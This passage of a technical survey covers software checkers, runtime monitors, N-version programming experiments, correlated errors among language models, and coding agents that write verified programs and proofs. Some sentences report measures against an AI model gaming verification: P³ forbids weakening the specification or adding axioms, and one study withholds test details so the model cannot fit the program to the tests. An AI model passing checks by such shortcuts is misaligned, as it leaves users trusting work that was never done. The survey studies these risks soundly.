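How far a user can trust an accepted output depends on the quality of the generator as well as the checker's error rate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs from generators of different quality.

| Wrong outputs from the generator | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
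|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 99% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

The checker is the same in every row, but most of the outputs it accepts in the last row are wrong because that generator produces so few right ones. False rejections increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the checker also rejected half of the right outputs, that share would double to 2.4% in the first row.

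Retrying until the checker accepts does not improve these shares. With the generator in the last row, each fresh attempt passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, so acceptance takes about 17 attempts on average. The accepted output has an 83% chance of being wrong. With a single attempt, the user would receive a wrong output only 5% of the time, and usually no output.

This calculation assumes the 5% is random, but a partial checker misses the same kinds of error every time. The test for order in the sorting example, for instance, can't detect a missing number. Suppose 80% of outputs are right, 15% are out of order, and 5% are in order but missing a number. Retrying until an output passes removes all the disordered outputs but raises the share with a missing number from 5% to 5/85, or 5.9%.

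Repeating the test on an accepted output gives the same result, unlike repeating Freivalds' test, which uses new random bits each time and so can catch an error it missed before. A generator that corrects itself after each rejection does not solve the problem either, because rejections reveal only errors in order.

### What a runtime monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor can observe only what has happened so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proves that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens. Any run that violates the property does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, "the pump never delivers more than ten units in an hour" is a safety property, which the monitor can enforce by adding up the doses and stopping the pump before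 the one that would exceed the limit.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the patient eventually receives the evening dose". No finite run violates it, because the dose may still come, so the monitor is never triggered. Stopping the pump would only prevent the dose from arriving. In Schneider's example, once a seller has been paid, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

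Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since a dose that has not arrived by eight o'clock is late whatever happens next. The monitor still cannot enforce the deadline, because it can only stop the program, and time keeps passing after that. Schneider points out that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. A monitor that can take actions of its own could, for example, give a missed dose, but it would then be a second controller that also needs checking.

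A system can be safe in the technical sense and still cause harm. An insulin pump that delivers nothing satisfies every limit on overdoses, but the patient may die. A monitor therefore needs a safe state to put the system in. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight needs its controls, so something else has to take over from the part that the monitor has stopped.

The system must also be able to reach the safe state in time. Suppose the water in a tank rises by 2 centimetres per second, a monitor reads the level once a second, and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. If the water keeps flowing at full speed until the valve has closed, the level can rise by 22 centimetres after it passes the monitor's threshold. The threshold must therefore be at least 22 centimetres below the rim. If it were at the rim, the monitor would detect every overflow too late to prevent it. The Simplex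 design, covered in the section on aviation, applies the same idea by switching to a simpler controller while that controller can still recover the system.

Restarting a failed computer is another way to return to a safe state, if the system can survive the interruption. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying during the restart, and the pilot did not notice. A restart works when the condition that caused the failure is brief, but it offers little protection when the condition lasts, as when an aircraft is flying upside down, because the restarted software receives the same inputs.

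## Experiments on whether separate checks fail separately

Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that separately written programs will fail together when some inputs are harder than others, but not how often. Researchers have measured how often they do since the 1980s, first with programs written by students and recently with programs written by language models.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming takes a majority vote among separately written programs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its leading advocate, argued that writing the versions separately makes two of them unlikely to produce the same error at the same point. Some engineers went further and assumed that versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986.

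Researchers gave 27 students at two universities the same six-page specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, tested their own programs and submitted them to an acceptance test of 200 inputs. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs that resembled real use. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong. Six versions never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%.

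The test of independence compares how often two or more versions failed on the same input with how often they should have. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independence implies that

- no version fails with probability P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)
- exactly one fails with probability P₁, the sum over all versions of pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) for the others
- two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁.

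If the versions failed independently, each at the average rate of 0.0007, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 170 inputs in a million. Unequal rates make this number smaller. In the experiment, exactly two versions failed together on 551 inputs, and as many as eight failed together on others. The total number of inputs with shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction; 2.6 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

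Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that majority voting among three versions still lowered the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004, a roughly 17-fold reduction. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 450-fold.

The faults that made versions fail together often looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

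### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment had measured casual programming, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They considered the program too small, the specification too short and the 200-input acceptance test inadequate. They also cited their own later study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Testing after acceptance found one more identical pair.

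Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a vote fails when versions fail on the same input, whatever the cause. They found no evidence that the study had tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own versions were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In one of these experiments, the average version failed on 27% of the test inputs and a vote among three failed on 20%, although those inputs may have been unusually difficult.

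The strongest support for Knight and Leveson's conclusion came from a NASA project. Four universities produced 20 versions of another program by a method close to UCLA's, and the analysis also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment showing that. They claimed only that independence did not hold for their program, and their participants were students, as in the other university experiments.

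Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more for checking than for voting. He argued that a system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar errors, because otherwise they disagree and the system can refuse to answer. Knight and Leveson count a missing answer as a failure, which is right for an aircraft. But a reactor can shut down when its two programs disagree, so the important number is how often both are wrong and still agree.

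### Programmers who wrote their own checks

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) used programs for the same missile task to compare voting with self-checks, which are tests inside a program that signal a possible error. They hired 24 graduate students, who each wrote checks from the specification alone and then added checks to an existing program whose code they could see.

The students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks that could have caught an error missed it because the programmer had put them in the wrong place, and many others raised false alarms. Checks based only on the specification found less than both kinds used together. But the checks exposed faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. The researchers attributed this to the checks' access to intermediate values, since a vote compares only final results.

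### Thousands of programs from an online judge

Twenty-seven programs are enough to reject independence but too few to measure how much a second program or a check usually helps. Van der Meulen worked from a collection of more than 2.5 million programs from the Online Judge, a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems. Most problems had a benchmark of 2,500 or 10,000 inputs.

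For reliable programs, comparing the outputs of two separately written versions cut the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 runs and their failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000. Only unreliable programs failed almost independently, because their many different faults had little overlap.

Using different programming languages added little. C and C++ programmers made many different mistakes in loops that count from one number to another, whereas Pascal programmers made almost none, because Pascal has a simpler notation for such loops. Most other kinds of fault occurred in all three languages.

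Run-time checks, which test a few properties of each output, reduced undetected failures much less than a second program did. Across three problems, the checks reduced undetected failures by a factor of less than 2 on average for programs that on average failed undetected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 runs. Most checks either worked very well on unreliable programs or had no effect. Checks of whether a single answer was plausible caught different failures from checks of whether several answers were consistent, so using both worked better than using either alone.

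In a further experiment, van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla, who runs the site, also asked submitters for checkers. The original task was to turn a word into a palindrome (a word that reads the same in both directions) by inserting as few letters as possible. The checkers had to test seven properties of each answer, including whether the new word was a palindrome, whether it contained the old one, and whether its length matched the stated number of insertions. The experiment combined 196 solutions with 115 checkers by other submitters.

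The checkers reduced undetected failures by a factor of between 1 and 3. The improvement was small mainly because the seven properties they test leave out the hardest requirement, which is to use as few insertions as possible. For the word *aab*, the answer *aabaa* passes all seven tests with two insertions, although *baab* needs only one. Bugs in the checkers mattered less, since a correct checker did hardly better than the average submitted one.

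These programs are much smaller than safety-critical software, and mostly students wrote them, resubmitting as needed until the site accepted their work. Van der Meulen also found some copied programs, mostly correct ones. Two studies compared commercial products, with mixed results. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran nine packages for processing seismic data on the same input, and software errors made the results differ in the first or second decimal place. Ilir Gashi studied reported bugs in four database servers and found very few that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two.

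### How often language models share wrong answers

The cheapest way to check one language model's answer is with a second model, but how useful this is depends on how often both make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply because both are right.

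| Collection | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies, so choosing two accurate models does not ensure that they make different mistakes.

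A model can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the checker accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, it would accept 17%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

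Majority votes can also fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Part of the agreement between models may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can attract every model, and if the answer key is wrong, two correct models count as sharing an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports confident errors that GPT and Claude models shared, and lists flawed questions among the possible causes. Its sample was only 46 questions, and some of its results were not statistically significant.

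### The missile program again, written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 language models in five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test of 200 inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs that followed.

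| Versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115 | 429 |
| 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| 17 in Rust | 5 | 419 |
| 13 in Pascal | 3 | 419 |

The first row understates the dependence because one version failed on 10,469 inputs. If the versions failed independently, about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures would involve that version.

Most of the failures came from one geometric calculation, which determines whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the given radius is 6, these versions wrongly report that the points do not fit. Versions from different agents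 and in all three languages had this error.

A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method. However, one version's 10,469 failures make up more than half of all failures by individual versions, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. The worst trios all failed on 419 inputs, because two wrong members outvote a correct one.

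Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more tasks, testing twelve models on 224 contest problems in five languages. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, they should share about FᵢFⱼ/T failures by chance. For example, if one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they should share about one failure. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

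A vote among five versions achieved 44% of the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The models were older and mostly small, and the researchers had removed problems that were very easy or very hard. Ron and colleagues used much stronger models and still found shared failures, though on only one task.

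### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Language models often write both a program and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept only the faulty programs. The model that wrote each program also wrote its tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

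Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose the faults that were hardest to detect, so the comparison between them is more informative than their absolute values. A model that has just written a wrong program tends to write tests that expect its wrong output. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models write more tests that confirm a bug when the prompt contains the buggy code. Only about 3% of the tests written from such prompts exposed the bug by failing on the buggy program and passing on the corrected one.

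The students in the 1990 study did better when they could base checks on the code, but language models did worse when they could see it. This may be because the students were adding checks to existing programs and used the code to find values worth checking, whereas the models used it as a guide to the right answer. For generated code, it is safer to write the tests from the task description before the code exists, although a model that misreads the description can make the same mistake in both the tests and the code.

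### Checkers inferred from existing tests

*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to turn existing human-written tests into runtime monitors. When the tool asks the model for a checker, it withholds the code of the functions under test so that the model cannot copy mistakes from that code.

In one example, a function returns the names of the items stored under an entry in a database. The existing test checks that the result is empty for a new entry, and again after adding and removing an item. A faulty function that always returns nothing passes this test. FlyCatcher generated a checker that keeps its own list of items and updates it with every addition and removal. As soon as the program adds an item, the checker's list contains one item but the function returns no names, so the checker raises an alarm.

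Souza and colleagues applied the tool to 400 tests from four large Java systems. With Claude Sonnet 4, it produced 334 checkers that passed its own validation, and 300 of them also raised no false alarms on the systems' full test suites. Without feedback from failed attempts, only 48 checkers would have passed validation.

Passing those tests shows only that a checker rarely rejects normal behaviour. To measure whether the checkers catch errors, the researchers planted small faults in Zookeeper, one of the four systems. The existing tests missed 1,822 of them, and the checkers caught 26 of these, or 1.4%. This figure somewhat understates how well the checkers catch errors, since 18 of the 30 missed faults that the researchers inspected did not change the program's behaviour, and the tests never triggered the other 12.

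An earlier tool, T2C, caught 5 of the same 26 faults. FlyCatcher's reported 5.2-fold advantage is uncertain because the researchers did not run T2C on the faults that FlyCatcher missed. In simulated use with network faults, FlyCatcher's checkers raised 169 false alarms in 5.5 million calls on Zookeeper and none in 37,600 calls on Cassandra, but more than half of the checkers never ran. The checkers slowed the test runs by 3% to 40%.

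The validation step also limits how independent these checkers can be. FlyCatcher rejects any checker that makes the existing program fail its tests. If those tests trigger a bug in the program but still pass, FlyCatcher rejects a checker that detects the bug and prompts the model to change the checker.

### What makes a check independent in practice

Using different authors is not enough to make failures independent. The programs written by students at two universities and by agents from different companies failed on the same inputs because the same parts of the task were hard for all the students and agents.

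If a checker uses a different method from the program it checks, its hard steps can be different too. In the missile example, it could draw a circle of radius 6 around the midpoint of (0, 0) and (10, 0). All three points lie inside, which disproves the claim that they do not fit. The checker never has to calculate the smallest circle, the step that many versions got wrong. It is also simple enough for an engineer to prove that it never rejects a correct answer.

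A different method does not help if the checker's author has misread the same specification. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous rule about angles, which the reference program and several versions implemented differently. A checker can catch such errors only if its requirements come from another source, such as the safety case or the physics of the system.

Simple checkers are easier to get right, but many test too little. In van der Meulen's data, a second complete program prevented far more undetected failures than simple run-time checks because it covered the whole task. The certifying algorithms described earlier avoid this trade-off because their checkers are simple but still test the full postcondition.

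None of these experiments varied the author, the method and the source of the specification separately, so the relative importance of these three factors is still a matter of judgement. An engineer can test how well a particular checker catches a particular generator's errors by running it on wrong outputs the generator produced, rather than on planted errors.

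## Experiments with language models that write code and proofs

A second language model that checks the first one's work may repeat its mistakes. A proof assistant checks differently, accepting a program only with a proof that covers every allowed input. Several research groups have therefore asked language models to write the proof as well as the program.

### The generate-and-verify loop

The experiments share a basic procedure:

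1. The model receives a task. If the task is in ordinary language, the model first writes a formal specification.
2. It writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks both. If a step fails, it returns an error and the statement that still needs a proof.
4. The model repairs the proof or the program and submits again, until the checker accepts or the time runs out.

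With an automatic verifier such as Dafny, the model writes annotations such as loop invariants, and a solver tries to do the rest.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, use the example of finding the largest number in a list. Slightly adapted, the Lean code is:

```
def IsMax (xs : List Int) (m : Int) : Prop :=
  m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m            -- specification

def largest : (xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → Int
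  | [a], _ => a                        -- one number
  | a :: b :: rest, _ =>               -- two or more
      max a (largest (b :: rest) (by simp))

theorem largest_correct (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
  IsMax xs (largest xs h) := sorry     -- proof obligation
```

The specification requires that m is in the list (∈) and (∧) that every number x in the list (∀) is at most m. The precondition, `xs ≠ []`, requires a non-empty list. For two or more numbers, the program compares the first number, a, with the largest of the rest. The theorem is the proof obligation, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Lean only warns about `sorry`, so a benchmark has to reject files that still contain it.

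The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The claim is immediate for a list with one number. For a longer list, let m be the result for the rest, and suppose m is correct. If a ≤ m, the program returns m, which is in the list and at least as large as a. Otherwise it returns a, which is larger than m and therefore larger than all the other numbers.

Suppose the model had instead written a program that starts with 0 as its result and replaces the result whenever it finds a larger number in the list. For the list −3, −5, this program returns 0. The proof would fail at the claim that the result is in the list, which shows the model where to look for the bug.

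Starting with the first number instead of 0 makes that program correct, but its proof is still harder than the one above. The proof needs a general statement about a running maximum with any starting value, which the specification doesn't contain. Li and colleagues' system, P³, therefore has the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either. Its instructions also forbid the model from changing the specification or adding its own axioms, since either would let it prove an easier theorem.

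Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, used a similar loop to produce adaptive cruise control software, with static checks, unit tests and a driving simulator in place of a proof checker. They withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model to keep it from fitting the program to those tests. A proof checker can return every detail of a failure, because a program cannot pass by handling only a few known cases.

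### The CLEVER benchmark

Early benchmarks tested only part of this work. DafnyBench (2024) supplied the program and its specification, and the model had to add only the annotations. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with two stages. In the first, the model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the second, the model writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference specification. According to Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, the best early result was one problem solved out of 161, with ten minutes of computing time.

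In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on the same problems. Each agent had one attempt at each step, and Claude Code had up to an hour per attempt.

| Problems solved | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, by CLEVER's own scoring (of 161) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against a sound reference (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
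| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |

Claude Code's success rate, in the last row, is 96.2%. The first version of the paper reported 98.1% (154 of 157), but three of those 154 programs lacked a valid specification under the later version's criteria.

The gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted these findings. In 13 more problems, the English description allowed a valid reading that differed from the reference. The last row leaves out four problems that no agent could fairly be expected to solve. Two of them depended on open conjectures about the Collatz sequence and Fibonacci primes.

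Of the 80 flawed references, 48 expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean, and 21 were based on a misreading of the English description. The most common mistake in Lean, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if the input list is not empty, the result is its largest number. Written with "and", it requires every input list to be non-empty, which no program can ensure. CLEVER's equivalence test accepts any two specifications that no program can satisfy, because both are false for every program. Claude proved two such worthless equivalences.

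Other reference specifications were too weak. Claude wrote programs and valid proofs for 34 of the flawed specifications, so the proof stage alone did not reveal those errors. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark from the same month as CLEVER, had already criticised CLEVER's scoring for assuming that the reference specification is sound and complete.

Sosso and colleagues conclude that CLEVER no longer distinguishes the best agents from one another. On the problems with sound references, the top two agents differ by only two programs, and much of the remaining difficulty comes from the scoring. They recommend repairing the specifications and moving to tasks with several functions or whole code repositories.

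Lean checked the proofs behind the 96.2% figure, but not whether the agents' specifications were valid. Claude judged that in its own reports, which the researchers reviewed by hand. Such a review is feasible for 161 short functions, but for larger systems it is much harder to tell whether a specification matches what its users meant.

### From single functions to libraries

Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Lean4Commit0, from 108 open-source libraries. In each task, the agent has to write all of a library's core functions and prove all the theorems about them, some of which relate several functions. For Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote computers, one theorem requires that looking up a setting returns the value last stored. Another requires that a later value with higher precedence replaces an earlier one.

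The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved with each of three sets of instructions. Each attempt had a budget of $30 and three hours.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No special instructions | Program first, then proof | Joint plan (P³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, single functions | 189 | 68.8% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms | 77 | 39.0% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0, libraries | 108 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |

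Joint planning helped on all three benchmarks and with the three other models tested, but the best result on libraries was only 24 out of 108. Part of the drop may occur because a library has about five theorems on average. An agent that proved each of five theorems with an independent probability of 74% would complete only 22% of such libraries. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance. Their tasks also cover selected functions rather than whole projects.

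Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, report a larger single program, an interpreter that imitates a processor by executing the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V architecture. They gave the task to an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, which worked from sentences in the RISC-V manual. Within 30 minutes and without human help, the agent produced 1,859 lines of definitions, specifications and proofs that Rocq accepted. A tool then translated the verified functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 lines of unverified code for input and output.

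One instruction, JALR, jumps to an address that the processor computes by adding an offset to the number in a register and setting the lowest bit to 0. The agent proved that the new address is always even:

pc(exec_JALR(s, rd, rs1, off)) mod 2 = 0.

Here pc is the address of the next instruction, s is the state of the machine, rd and rs1 are registers, and off is the offset. This theorem would also hold for a program that always jumps to address 0. A second theorem rules that out by giving the formula for the address. However, the program and the second theorem use the same helper functions. If the function that converts the offset were wrong, both sides of the equation would contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed.

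The interpreter passed all 265 tests, but a language model had written those tests too. Fang and Xiong also ran it on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without a crash or a hang. This does not show that the results were right. The guarantee also depends on the translation from Rocq to C++ being correct, which they assume.

The same agent failed to finish in 30 minutes with Dafny. Fang and Xiong attribute this to the feedback, because Dafny's solver timed out without indicating what was wrong, whereas Rocq showed the unproved statement. This explanation is plausible, but they report only one run with each tool.

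None of these proofs covers timing or the behaviour of real hardware. The theorem about `largest` would hold however slowly the program ran. Li and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes met a specification with an impractically slow algorithm, so they added an instruction about method or speed to each task. Lean does not check whether the program follows that instruction. The Lean and Rocq experiments did not test whether programs could respond before a deadline or cope with faulty sensors, as a flight controller must.

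### Bounded model checking led by agents

Some projects handle much larger programs by checking fewer properties. A bounded model checker translates all runs of a program, up to a chosen number of loop iterations, into a formula. A solver then searches for an input that causes an error, such as reading outside an array. The checker needs preconditions for each function, which most code does not include. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which language models propose these preconditions and solvers check them.

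For example, one function reads four bytes from an address p without checking that they are readable. The model first proposes the precondition that p is not null. The solver finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes. The model then proposes the precondition that all four bytes are readable, under which the solver finds no error.

Tightening a precondition in this way can hide a real bug by excluding the inputs that trigger it. BMC-Agent therefore accepts the new condition only if the solver finds that the known callers cannot violate it. Code outside the project could still call the function with too few bytes.

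On 29 Linux driver programs, each with a known reachable error, the model checker CBMC found 10 errors when run alone and 18 when directed by BMC-Agent. On 27 smaller tasks, BMC-Agent did no better than CBMC alone. Sun and colleagues also tested BMC-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines written largely with AI assistance. BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. An earlier system, FM-Agent, reported 120, of which the reviewers confirmed 20.

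The two systems mostly found bugs in different functions. FM-Agent found six cases where code broke its documented behaviour, such as reporting success after a failure, and BMC-Agent found none. By late November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues submitted. Acceptance by maintainers is better evidence of real defects than a review by the tool's own developers.

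When BMC-Agent finds no error in a function, the result holds only for the selected properties, up to the chosen bound and under the proposed conditions, so it doesn't show that the function behaves as intended.

### Four kinds of check on the same C++ programs

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs written by language models with 1,695 written by people for the same 851 contest problems. They checked the programs with functional tests, static analysis (which looks for suspicious code without running it), sanitizers (which detect memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs) and the bounded model checker ESBMC.

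| Programs with at least one finding | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser cppcheck | 38% | 45% |
| Sanitizers, of programs that compiled | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC, of programs on which it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The models' code did worse than people's code when checked with the sanitizers, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how many tests each program passed. The models' code did slightly better on the other two checks. The models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which are well behind current ones, so the comparison between checks matters more here than the one between models and people.

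The sanitizers and ESBMC rarely flagged the same programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120. In one program that only the sanitizers flagged, a counter overflowed after more than two billion loop iterations. ESBMC examined only the first ten and reported success.

In another program, ESBMC found an overflow when the input n is the smallest number the computer can store. No public test contained such a value. ESBMC treats every input as allowed, so many of its counterexamples use values that the problem statement excludes. It also reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. Many of these disagreements therefore reflect different bounds and preconditions, and the number of checks a program passes would be a poor measure of its safety.

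### Partial checking in a steel mill

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) studied controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers as short Python programs and improved them with feedback from a simulator.

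The researchers checked 174 controllers against 11 properties. They used Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas. Where Z3 could not decide, they used 207 test inputs instead. The table shows the three safety properties together and four of the others.

| Property | Z3 proved | Z3 disproved | Z3 left open | Failed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls below the target thickness, exceeds the limit per pass or removes a negative amount | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
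| Waits at least as long when the steel's grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Rolls no faster when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Removes at least as much from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Changes speed with force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The safety proofs succeeded for every controller because the simulator supplies, before each pass, a list containing only reductions that respect the target and the limit. Z3 proved that any choice from this list is safe in that sense. The proofs therefore provide little evidence of how good a controller is.

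The highest-scoring controller satisfied all three safety properties but failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range of conditions used in the search. In one of these jobs, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it still had to remove 3.400015 mm, slightly more than the list's maximum of 3.4 mm, so it skipped its finishing step and requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller repeated the request until the job ended.

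None of these five failures violated any of the three proved properties, so even perfect proofs could not have prevented them. In the earlier formula for a partial checker, s, the share of failures that violate a checked property, is therefore zero for these failures. The properties also set no limit on the force and torque that a pass produces. Across 81 other test jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller.

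Siboni and colleagues suggest also requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the list allows a 1 mm pass. This requirement would have exposed the stall, and Z3 could check it the same way as the safety properties. But it would not guarantee that the job finishes in time, because going from 100 mm to 2 mm in 1 mm steps takes 98 passes and the simulator stops after 25.

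The checker also had bugs. When the program that translates Python for Z3 could not translate a line, it sometimes kept a variable's old value. For the best controller, this left the reduction at a constant 0, so Z3 "proved" that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. In fact, with a target of 5 mm, the controller removes 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm from one of 7.05 mm. The same bug produced false proofs for 62 other controllers. Another bug made the checker compare a formula with itself, so a different property passed for all 174 controllers. After the correction, Z3 could prove that property for only 98.

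## Experiments on whether specifications say what was meant

A proof can be correct and still useless, like the earlier proof about a program that returns the empty list for every input. This can happen in three ways:

- The postcondition is too weak. In the extreme case every output satisfies it, so every program passes.
- No input satisfies the precondition, so again every program passes. Suppose the precondition of an insulin pump's dosing program requires, by mistake, a blood sugar both below 4 and above 10. A proof checker would then accept any dosing rule.
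- The proof is about a model of the program, and the real code behaves differently.

A specification is vacuous if every program meets it.

### How a false claim became provable

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested systems that translate mathematical reasoning from ordinary language into Lean. One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false. Kimina, a language model trained for such translations, then produced a theorem that Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write as follows:

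```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here `x : ℕ` makes x a natural number, and h is the assumption that 3ˣ = 5. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the assumption. An "if A, then B" statement is true whenever A is false, so Lean accepts a proof of this theorem. It would also accept a proof with any other number in place of 51. If x is a real number, the assumption holds for x ≈ 1.46 and the conclusion is false. Kimina made x a real number when it translated the correct version.

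Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for a translation that loses an error in the original. Their benchmark has 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, each paired with a version that a language model had altered to make it false. The system under test translates both versions, and an automatic prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translation has lost the error.

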